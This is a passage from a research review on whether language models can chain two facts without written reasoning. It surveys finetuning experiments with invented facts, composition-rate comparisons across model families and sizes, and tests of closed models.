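*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* found a stricter limit in models of 250,000 to 15 million parameters. The training data included every fact as a single-fact question but left out all two-hop questions that contained a chosen element, such as a particular first entity or a particular second fact. The models could answer new two-hop questions only if every element had appeared in the same position in another two-hop question. Unlike Ye and colleagues' model, they also failed when the first hop had not appeared in other two-hop questions, perhaps because they were much smaller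 or saw a smaller share of their facts combined in training.

That paper also estimated how much information the models had stored, and the estimates were consistent with Wang and colleagues' idea that a model needs a separate copy of each fact for each hop. If so, size matters because two copies need twice the storage capacity, but extra capacity alone does not make a model learn the second copy.

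Ye and colleagues also trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 1.5 billion parameters, on their data. It went through the same stages, although its accuracy on unfamiliar first hops fluctuated widely. They do not report its results on unfamiliar second hops, where the smaller model failed, so it is unclear whether size helps there.

### Invented facts in large pretrained models

All of these models learned from little besides the test facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) instead used models that had already been through ordinary pretraining: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. They finetuned these models on invented facts about 693 married couples, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born.

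Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, and the two facts about a couple were always in separate documents. For 450 couples, the finetuning data also contained the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn what such questions require. For the other 243 couples, the data contained only the single facts.

All four models recalled the single facts about those 243 couples perfectly, and they did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was at chance. For the two open models, Balesni and colleagues could also measure the probability given to the right city. It was about the same as for a city picked at random from the other answers, so these models did not favor the right answer even slightly.

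Size made no visible difference here. GPT-4o, which is far larger by Epoch AI's estimate, did no better than the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It also did worse than GPT-4o-mini when writing out its steps, and Balesni and colleagues suspect that a weakness in OpenAI's finetuning service is the cause. GPT-4o's failure after this finetuning is therefore weak evidence about what a model of its size could do.

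They then tried to give Llama 3 8B the ability by training the marriages into the lower layers and the birth cities into higher ones, so that the model stored the facts in the order it would need them. This barely helped. If the order of storage were the only obstacle, the model should have answered about half of the questions correctly even without the intervention, since half of the pairs would have ended up in the right order by chance. Training the model to represent the spouse internally also failed, because it learned to do so only for the training questions.

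| First fact | Second fact | Where the model learned them | Two-hop accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Invented | Separate finetuning documents | Chance |
| Invented | Invented | Same finetuning document | Above chance |
| Invented | Invented | Same document, facts about 3 other couples in between | Lower, but above chance |
| Invented | Invented | Same document, facts about 10 other couples in between | Chance |
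| Invented | Invented | Prompt only, no finetuning | Above chance |
| Invented | Real | First in finetuning, second in pretraining | About 20% |

A model that answers correctly when both facts appear in the same document may not have combined them. When "Russ" and "Showing" appear close together, the model can learn to associate them directly, without going through Hay. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation. Even with three other couples in the document, a model that had learned only which cities appeared alongside Russ would beat chance. With ten couples in between, accuracy fell to chance, but the model still assigned slightly more probability to the right answers than to random ones.

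These documents name the bridge entity, as does the text that failed in Karmim and colleagues' experiment, so the two results are hard to reconcile. Llama 3 8B is ten times larger than their largest model and had been pretrained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, and either difference might matter. Both studies suggest that the number of documents mentioning two related facts is a poor measure of how much practice a model gets at chaining them.

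### One real fact is enough

The last row of the table, from Balesni and colleagues, is the most informative. They finetuned Llama 3 8B on invented facts that link fictional people to real things, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked who created her favourite language, or when it was released, so the model had to supply the second fact from its pretraining. They repeated this across 17 datasets of about 20 invented facts each and 63 types of question.

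The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It correctly answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without written steps, though this varied considerably by question type. Dividing 20% by the share of questions for which it knew both facts gives a composition rate of roughly 30%.

Nadia does not exist, so no document could have combined her favourite language with its creator, and the finetuning data contained no two-hop questions. This rules out the strictest version of the claim that exposure is necessary, which holds that a model can answer a two-hop question about a person only if pretraining has put that person in a combined context. A weaker version remains possible. Scala was certainly in Llama's pretraining data, and some of that text may have used facts about Scala as second hops, for instance by mentioning the creator of "the language Spark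 is written in". Ye and colleagues' results require only that sort of exposure, and their model eventually handled a first fact that it had never seen combined.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, also challenge the weaker version. They tested new facts as the first hop, as with Nadia, and as the second. In the second test, they finetuned OLMo-7b on facts such as "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" and asked for the mayor of the city that contains a certain temple. The model had never seen the new fact as a second hop, yet finetuning moved the right answer up its ranking of possible answers. This measure is lenient, because an answer can rise without becoming the model's first choice, but Ye and colleagues' rule predicts no improvement at all.

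### Why a real fact might help

One explanation is that composition depends on how well the model learned the bridge entity in pretraining. Tokyo and Scala appear in thousands of contexts, sometimes as the answer to a question and sometimes as its subject, while Hay appears in only two facts. Balesni and colleagues suggest that when a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns an internal representation for producing the name "Hay", and that this representation may not work as the starting point for another lookup. A model trained on an entity in many roles may have developed one representation that serves both purposes. This would explain why a new fact about Tokyo works in either position, and it would mean that entity frequency matters for composition as well as recall.

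The other explanation is that pretraining stores facts in a way that finetuning does not reproduce. Balesni and colleagues checked the obvious differences between their two setups (the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases) and found that these did not account for the gap. They also point out that facts learned either way share some weaknesses, such as being hard to recall in reverse. They could not explain why one real fact makes such a difference.

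The experiments with small models are evidence against a simple split between pretraining and finetuning. Karmim and colleagues' model learned every biography in pretraining and still failed on unexposed people. If pretraining helps, it must be because ordinary pretraining text has something the biographies lack, most obviously variety. Model size can't explain the contrast between invented and real facts, since Llama 3 8B failed when both facts were invented and succeeded when only one was.

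Feng and colleagues propose that models learn to chain facts when pretraining shows them consequences of facts they have already learned. Suppose a model has learned that a woman lives in Tokyo and is then trained on a sentence saying that people in her city speak Japanese. It can predict "Japanese" by chaining the two facts, so training strengthens the parts of the model that do the chaining. If the model sees that sentence before it has learned where she lives, it can only memorise it. In further training experiments on OLMo-7b and three other models of similar size, models failed to draw the consequences of new facts when all the consequences in their training data had come before the facts. On this account, practice with facts about some people should transfer to others, but only if the training texts present facts before their consequences, an order that a count of compositional exposures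 does not record.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) gives another reason to look beyond counts. It tests a looser kind of inference, such as whether a model that has learned to answer "crab" for Paris also answers "crab" for Munich. Models recall some facts well but cannot make such inferences from them. The best predictor of generalisation, ahead of recall, was how easily a linear formula could read the fact out of the model before finetuning. This measure still helped after the researchers controlled for recall and for how often the subject appears in text. Nobody has shown that it also predicts success on two-hop questions.

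In all of these experiments, a question with one real fact also has a real bridge entity, so the results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Teaching a model two new facts about Scala, in separate documents, would distinguish between them. If the model could combine the facts, then its familiarity with Scala is what matters. If it couldn't, at least one of the facts would have to come from pretraining.

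## Comparing released model families

Released models have already learned real facts in ordinary pretraining, so testing them on those facts avoids the question of whether models learn invented facts the same way. The drawback is that researchers don't control how often each fact appeared in the training data. Comparing two released models also isolates the effect of size or training data only to the extent that their developers kept everything else the same.

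*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. The compositionality gap is the share of questions a model got wrong among those whose single facts it knew, or one minus the composition rate. As model size increased, accuracy rose faster on single facts than on two-hop questions, so the gap did not shrink. Since every GPT-3 size was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, the extra parameters seem to have improved recall but not composition.

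In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) found that the gap shrinks in newer models. The composition rate rose from 28% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 61% in the 405-billion one, and from 26% in the 1-billion OLMo 2 to 51% in the 32-billion one. The gains got smaller as the models grew, and the instruction-tuned 405-billion Llama 3 did no better than the 70-billion one.

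These rates come from four tasks with 100 questions each. One task is to name the capital of the country where a park lies, and another is to give the birth year of a book's author. The other two are to give the Spanish word for a word's opposite and to double the sum of a number and 100. So half of the test has little to do with chaining facts about named things.

### What each comparison holds fixed

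Comparing sizes within one family works best when the developer trained every size on the same text. Meta did this for all three sizes of Llama 2. EleutherAI trained each of its Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens in the same order, so the spacing between repeated exposures is also the same. In the families that Khandelwal and Pavlick used, the training data is less closely matched across sizes.

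| Comparison | Parameters | Training tokens | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and 70B | 10 times as many | 2 trillion each | 32 layers against 80 |
| Pythia 70M and 12B | about 170 times as many | 300 billion each | Layers, learning rate |
| OLMo 2 1B and 32B | 32 times as many | 4 and 6 trillion | Layers, learning rate |
| Llama 3 1B and 70B | 70 times as many | up to 9 and about 15 trillion | Meta made the 1B model by cutting down an 8B one |
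| Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B | about the same | 2 and about 15 trillion | Data mixture, vocabulary |
| Two checkpoints of one Pythia or OLMo model | the same | whatever the two had read | Learning rate, sometimes the mixture |

OLMo 2 32B was trained on only 1.5 times as many tokens as the 1B version, so extra exposures are unlikely to explain much of its lead. Llama 3 1B is harder to interpret because Meta trained it partly to imitate the outputs of larger Llama models, rather than on plain text alone.

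Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B are nearly the same size, but Llama 3 was trained on about 7.5 times as many tokens. Meta also changed the data mixture, and says that the Llama 3 data contains four times as much code. Exposures to a fact (r × D) rise 7.5-fold only if r, the fact's rate per token, stays the same. If encyclopedic text fell from 4% of the mixture to 2%, for example, exposures to the facts in it would rise only 3.75-fold. Llama 3 also has a larger vocabulary, about 128,000 word pieces against 32,000 for Llama 2, so each of its tokens covers slightly more text on average.

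Checkpoints of a single model have the same size and design, and usually most of the same data mixture. Comparing them can show when in training an ability appears, but not whether it came from exposure to particular facts or from more text in general. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting new facts into a checkpoint, but only for those facts.

### The first hop improves with size and the second does not

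Scores on two-hop questions don't show which hop improves as models get larger. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for each hop separately inside the three Llama 2 models. Their dataset has 45,595 prompts of 52 types. One prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

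For the first hop, they took the model's internal state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into probabilities for the next word piece. They used the log probability of the start of "Stevie Wonder" as a recall score. They then changed the song to "Thriller", or changed "the singer" to "a plagiarist", so that the phrase no longer described Stevie Wonder. They counted the first hop as present if the original phrase gave the higher score. A model that never identified the singer should pass about half the time.

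For the second hop, they tested whether stronger recall of Stevie Wonder pushes the model towards what it says about his mother. Let p₁ be its predictions for the next word after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", and p₂ its predictions after the two-hop prompt. Their consistency score is

consistency = −½ H(p₁, p₂) − ½ H(p₂, p₁),

where H is the cross-entropy, which is lower when two sets of predictions agree. They took the direction in which a small change to the internal state raises the recall score fastest, and checked whether a step that way also raises consistency. Chance is again one half.

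The table gives the share of prompts that passed at each model's best layer.

| Test | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song changed | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| First hop, relation changed | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

As model size increased, the number of prompt types with a pass rate above 80% also rose on the first hop with the song changed, from 18 to 25 to 34 of the 52 types, but fell on the second hop, from 10 to 7 to 5. The share of prompts that passed both tests rose from 38% for the smallest model to 43% for the largest when the relation changed, but did not rise with size when the song changed.

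All three models were trained on the same number of tokens, so this is unusually direct evidence about size. It also fits Ye and colleagues' experiments, in which a model could use a fact as a second hop only if the fact had appeared in that role during training. If models learn to make second hops from practice in the text, three models trained on the same text should be about equally good at them. Yang and colleagues suggest that the second hop's failure to improve with size could explain why Press and colleagues saw no improvement in the gap.

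A model passes the second-hop test if its predictions move in the right direction at all, even if its answer stays wrong. Each test also examines one layer at a time, which would understate the 70-billion-parameter model's ability if that model spreads the same work over more of its 80 layers.

### Excluding questions with a shortcut

A model may answer correctly without finding the bridge entity. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the bridge entity inside Llama 3 3B when it answered correctly. They found clear traces of a word's opposite before the model translated that opposite into Spanish, but usually found no trace of a film's director when the model gave the director's birth year.

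Across tasks, such traces only weakly predicted accuracy (r² = 0.22). They were weaker where a single fixed shift could bring the model's representation of the input close to that of the answer (r² = 0.65). The model may therefore have learned to associate some film titles directly with years, perhaps from pages that mention both. A larger model can store more of these associations, which would raise its composition rate without any improvement in chaining.

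In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, first released in November 2024, Yang, Kassner and colleagues tried to remove questions that a model could answer through a shortcut. One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "the United States" without working out the year, because many documents about her mention that country. They excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training, along with cases where a model could guess the answer.

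The best models composed about 80% of the facts they knew when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. One possible reason is that text often describes a country's own attributes, such as its capital, anthem and president, but mostly mentions a year as a detail about something else. Models would then get much more practice at recalling facts about a country than about a year. A shortage of mentions can't explain the gap, since years appear everywhere in text and there are no more plausible birth years than countries.

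Filtering out questions whose two names appear in the same document removes more questions about famous people than about obscure ones, because famous names appear alongside many more other names. The filter can also miss pairs if the developer has not released the training data. Researchers must then search public corpora instead, and two names that never appear together there may still appear together in the model's training data.

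Even with better questions, the effect of model size remains unsettled. Working with invented facts, Balesni and colleagues concluded that models can certainly chain facts without writing out the steps, but that it is unclear how this ability scales with model size.

### Each model gets its own set of questions

The composition rate has another weakness, which affects both the GPT-3 and Llama 3 results. A small model recalls mostly famous facts, while a large model also recalls many obscure ones, so their rates are based on different sets of questions.

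Suppose a test has 200 questions about famous subjects and 800 about obscure ones, with these results:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Famous: both facts recalled | 180 | 200 |
| Famous: combined correctly | 108 (60%) | 140 (70%) |
| Obscure: both facts recalled | 40 | 600 |
| Obscure: combined correctly | 8 (20%) | 150 (25%) |
| Overall composition rate | 116 of 220 (53%) | 290 of 800 (36%) |

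The large model combines facts better in both groups, yet its overall rate is 17 points lower. The composition rate can therefore stay flat as models grow, as it does in GPT-3, even if the larger models are better at combining facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick's figures have the same problem, so the true gain in their model families could be larger than the published one.

The usual fix is to compare models only on questions whose facts they all recall. If the large model recalls the facts for all 220 of the small model's questions and keeps its two success rates, it combines the facts in 136 of them, or 62%, against the small model's 53%. The difference is now in the right direction. But the test has shrunk from 800 usable questions to 220, and 82% of those concern famous subjects, compared with 20% in the full test, so the result is weak evidence about obscure facts. Each rate also has a standard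 error of more than 3 points, so a 9-point difference is not conclusive. Adding an even smaller model would shrink the set further for all the models.

Another correction, which keeps more questions, is to compute the rate separately for famous and obscure subjects, then average the two with the same weights for each model. With weights of 20% for famous subjects and 80% for obscure ones, the small model gets 28% and the large one 34%. But the small model's rate on obscure subjects is based on 40 questions, with a standard error of about 6 points, and the few obscure facts it recalls are probably the easier ones.

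Luck can bias the comparison the other way. A model may answer a single-fact question correctly once without reliably knowing the fact, and a weaker model probably does this more often. If it then fails the two-hop question, that counts as a failure to combine facts. To guard against this, *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) required consistent answers to several wordings of each fact, as well as a correct answer to each sub-question. The consistency requirement removed 15% to 44% of the cases that had passed the sub-question check alone. Without it, the measured failure rate was 2.5 to 9.8 points higher overall.

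That strictness leaves few questions to analyze. From a benchmark of 390 questions, between 17 and 25 two-fact questions remained for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For models that had only been pretrained, fewer than five cases remained at any chain length.

### A regression on individual questions

Comparing models in pairs throws away much of the available information. A researcher with many models, many questions and a count for each fact could instead fit one equation to all the answers. For questions about a single fact, a simple version is

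log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b_N log N + b_D log D + b_r log r,

where p is the probability of a correct answer. With logs to base ten, each coefficient is the change in log odds from a tenfold increase. This equation is an illustration, not a published fit. It resembles the curve that Smith and colleagues fitted, with a term for D added.

The equation is useful because it tests how training tokens help. If they help only by adding exposures, then D and r matter only through their product, and since

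log(r × D) = log r + log D,

the two coefficients must be equal. If b_D is larger than b_r, more training text brings something besides exposures to the fact, such as general practice with language. If b_r is larger, a fact's share of the text matters more than the raw number of exposures, as Gu and colleagues' threshold would suggest.

A two-hop question depends on two facts, with rates r₁ and r₂. Doubling the tokens doubles exposures to both, so the prediction becomes b_D = b₁ + b₂. The equation should also include the rate of text that already combines the two facts. Such text had such a large effect in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* that omitting it could make the other coefficients badly misleading.

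If all three coefficients in the equation are 1 and Llama 2 7B has a 30% probability of answering a question correctly, the equation predicts 54% for Llama 2 70B, which has ten times the parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens. It predicts a similar 52% for Llama 3 8B, but almost all of that gain comes from training on 7.5 times as many tokens, because the model has only slightly more parameters than Llama 2 7B.

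Comparisons of real models can give the wrong answer for at least two reasons. One is that N and D tend to rise together. If their logs have a correlation of 0.95 across the models tested, the standard errors of b_N and b_D are about three times as large as they would be with no correlation. Asking more questions helps little, because 10,000 questions put to 12 models give 120,000 answers but only 12 pairs of N and D values. If the models were all perfectly compute-optimal, the correlation would be 1, and no amount of testing could separate the two coefficients.

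The other is random error in the document counts, which pulls b_r towards zero. Suppose the true values of b_D and b_r are both 0.8, and real differences account for 70% of the variation in the measured log r. The fitted b_r would then be around 0.56, and this noise would lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that tokens help in some way beyond exposure.

### Trading parameters for tokens at fixed compute

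The equation also cannot be right over a wide range. If training compute (6ND) is fixed, any increase in log N lowers log D by the same amount, so the log odds change linearly with log N, by b_N − b_D for every tenfold increase in model size. This has the absurd implication that a developer should put the whole compute budget into either parameters or text.

Roberts and colleagues trained models of different sizes at each compute budget, giving larger models fewer tokens. At their smallest budget, 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a model with 100 million parameters can train on 10 billion tokens, and one with 400 million on 2.5 billion. They measured the loss on the correct answers in 19 datasets of knowledge questions and code. For each budget, they fitted a U-shaped curve to the loss and took the model size at its lowest point as the best.

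At the bottom of the U, a small step towards more parameters helps exactly as much as the lost tokens hurt, so b_N and b_D are equal there. To the left of it, where models are too small for the budget, b_N is larger. Since knowledge questions favour more parameters than the standard optimum and code favours fewer, b_N exceeds b_D at that optimum for knowledge, and b_D exceeds b_N for code. (This carries over only loosely, since a loss is not the log odds of a correct answer.)

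The optimal model size for a skill also depends on the data mixture. At the smallest compute budget, Roberts and colleagues varied the share of knowledge text from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to 84%. Increasing the share of text relevant to a skill shifted that skill's optimum towards larger models, perhaps because the extra text contains more to store. The optima for knowledge and code coincided only when the mixture held about 2.1 times as much code as knowledge text.

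The values of b_N and b_D therefore depend on the skill, the mixture and how far a model is from its optimum. A researcher could not measure them once and reuse them, and two families with different mixtures may have different values. Even in these controlled runs, a two-variable power law like the one Hoffmann and colleagues used fitted the task scores poorly. Roberts and colleagues attribute this to noise and small test sets, and an analysis of a dozen released models would have both problems. They could not repeat the mixture tests at larger budgets because that would have taken well over 1,000 more models. None of their tasks tests composition, and the best split for it is still unknown.

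### Post-training

Released models usually go through further training after pretraining, to make them follow instructions or solve problems. This post-training can change the composition rate while N and D stay the same.

Yu and colleagues compared three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered questions about single facts correctly and consistently 88% to 90% of the time. The questions were about dates, such as whether the telephone or flight came first. Qwen3-8B failed none of its 17 surviving two-fact questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 12% of 25, and DeepHermes-3 failed 47% of 19. Such questions have only two possible answers, so DeepHermes-3 did about as well as guessing.

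Yu and colleagues attribute the differences to post-training, since the methods differed across the three models. But the models also differ in pretraining. Qwen3 was pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens, Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion, and Llama 3, on which DeepHermes builds, on about 15 trillion. The models' scores follow the same order, so the amount of pretraining data could explain the differences just as well.

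Yu and colleagues provide more convincing evidence because they started from a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave it extra training on chained questions, rewarding correct answers. Its failure rate on four-fact questions fell by 45 to 62 points, depending on the version, while its consistency on single facts changed by only 1 to 3 points. The improvement carried over only weakly to chain lengths left out of the extra training. Researchers comparing model generations can therefore mistake an effect of post-training for an effect of size or pretraining data, and the post-training effect can be as large as any difference in the size comparisons above.

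### Closed models

The least is known about the models that score highest. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on questions they had to answer immediately, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. He chose combinations of facts that hardly anyone would have written down, and wrote the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score under 5%.

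GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. On three-hop questions, the scores were 3.9%, 7% and 34%. No model did clearly better than chance on four hops. Many of the bridge entities are years. In another test, the best models of 2024 combined known facts only about 5% of the time when the bridge entity was a year. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but the progress is probably real.

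Some of it comes from the way Greenblatt asked. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro are with filler, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without it, Opus 4 scored 17% on two hops and Gemini 3 Pro 46%. The filler contains no information, so it presumably helps by giving the model more computation before it must answer. Neither the parameters nor the training data changed, and yet the score of Opus 4 nearly doubled. (Gemini 3 Pro does not allow users to switch its reasoning off. Greenblatt used a workaround and puts the chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated its scores at a little under 10%.)

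These models can recall the individual facts that such questions require, but often fail to combine them without written steps. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, and 96.8% of the chained ones when it could reason in writing. Without written steps, it scored lower on two-hop questions than the older Opus 4, which got 31%. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them along with the question, Opus 4.5 chained two and three facts perfectly, so it could follow the chain when it did not have to retrieve the facts from memory.

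How familiar the facts are also matters for some models. On a subset that Greenblatt expected to be better known, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. He tentatively attributes the drop to Gemini 3 Pro being especially good at recalling award winners, which the subset leaves out.

None of this shows whether size or data produced the gain from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro. N, D and r would all be missing from the regression. The companies do not publish parameter counts, token counts or details of post-training, and without the training text nobody can count exposures or check whether two facts appeared together. An outsider can fit only one number per model, which combines the effects of every difference between models. Opus 4's lead over Opus 4.5 could reflect a larger network, different text or different post-training, and nobody can tell which from the scores.

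When developers do not disclose a model's size, outside estimates are a poor substitute. Researchers can guess the size from the model's price and speed, but those also depend on hardware and profit margins. They could also try to infer it from how many obscure facts the model recalls, but that method assumes a known relationship between size, exposure to the facts in training, and recall. Using its estimates to separate the effects of size and data would therefore be circular.
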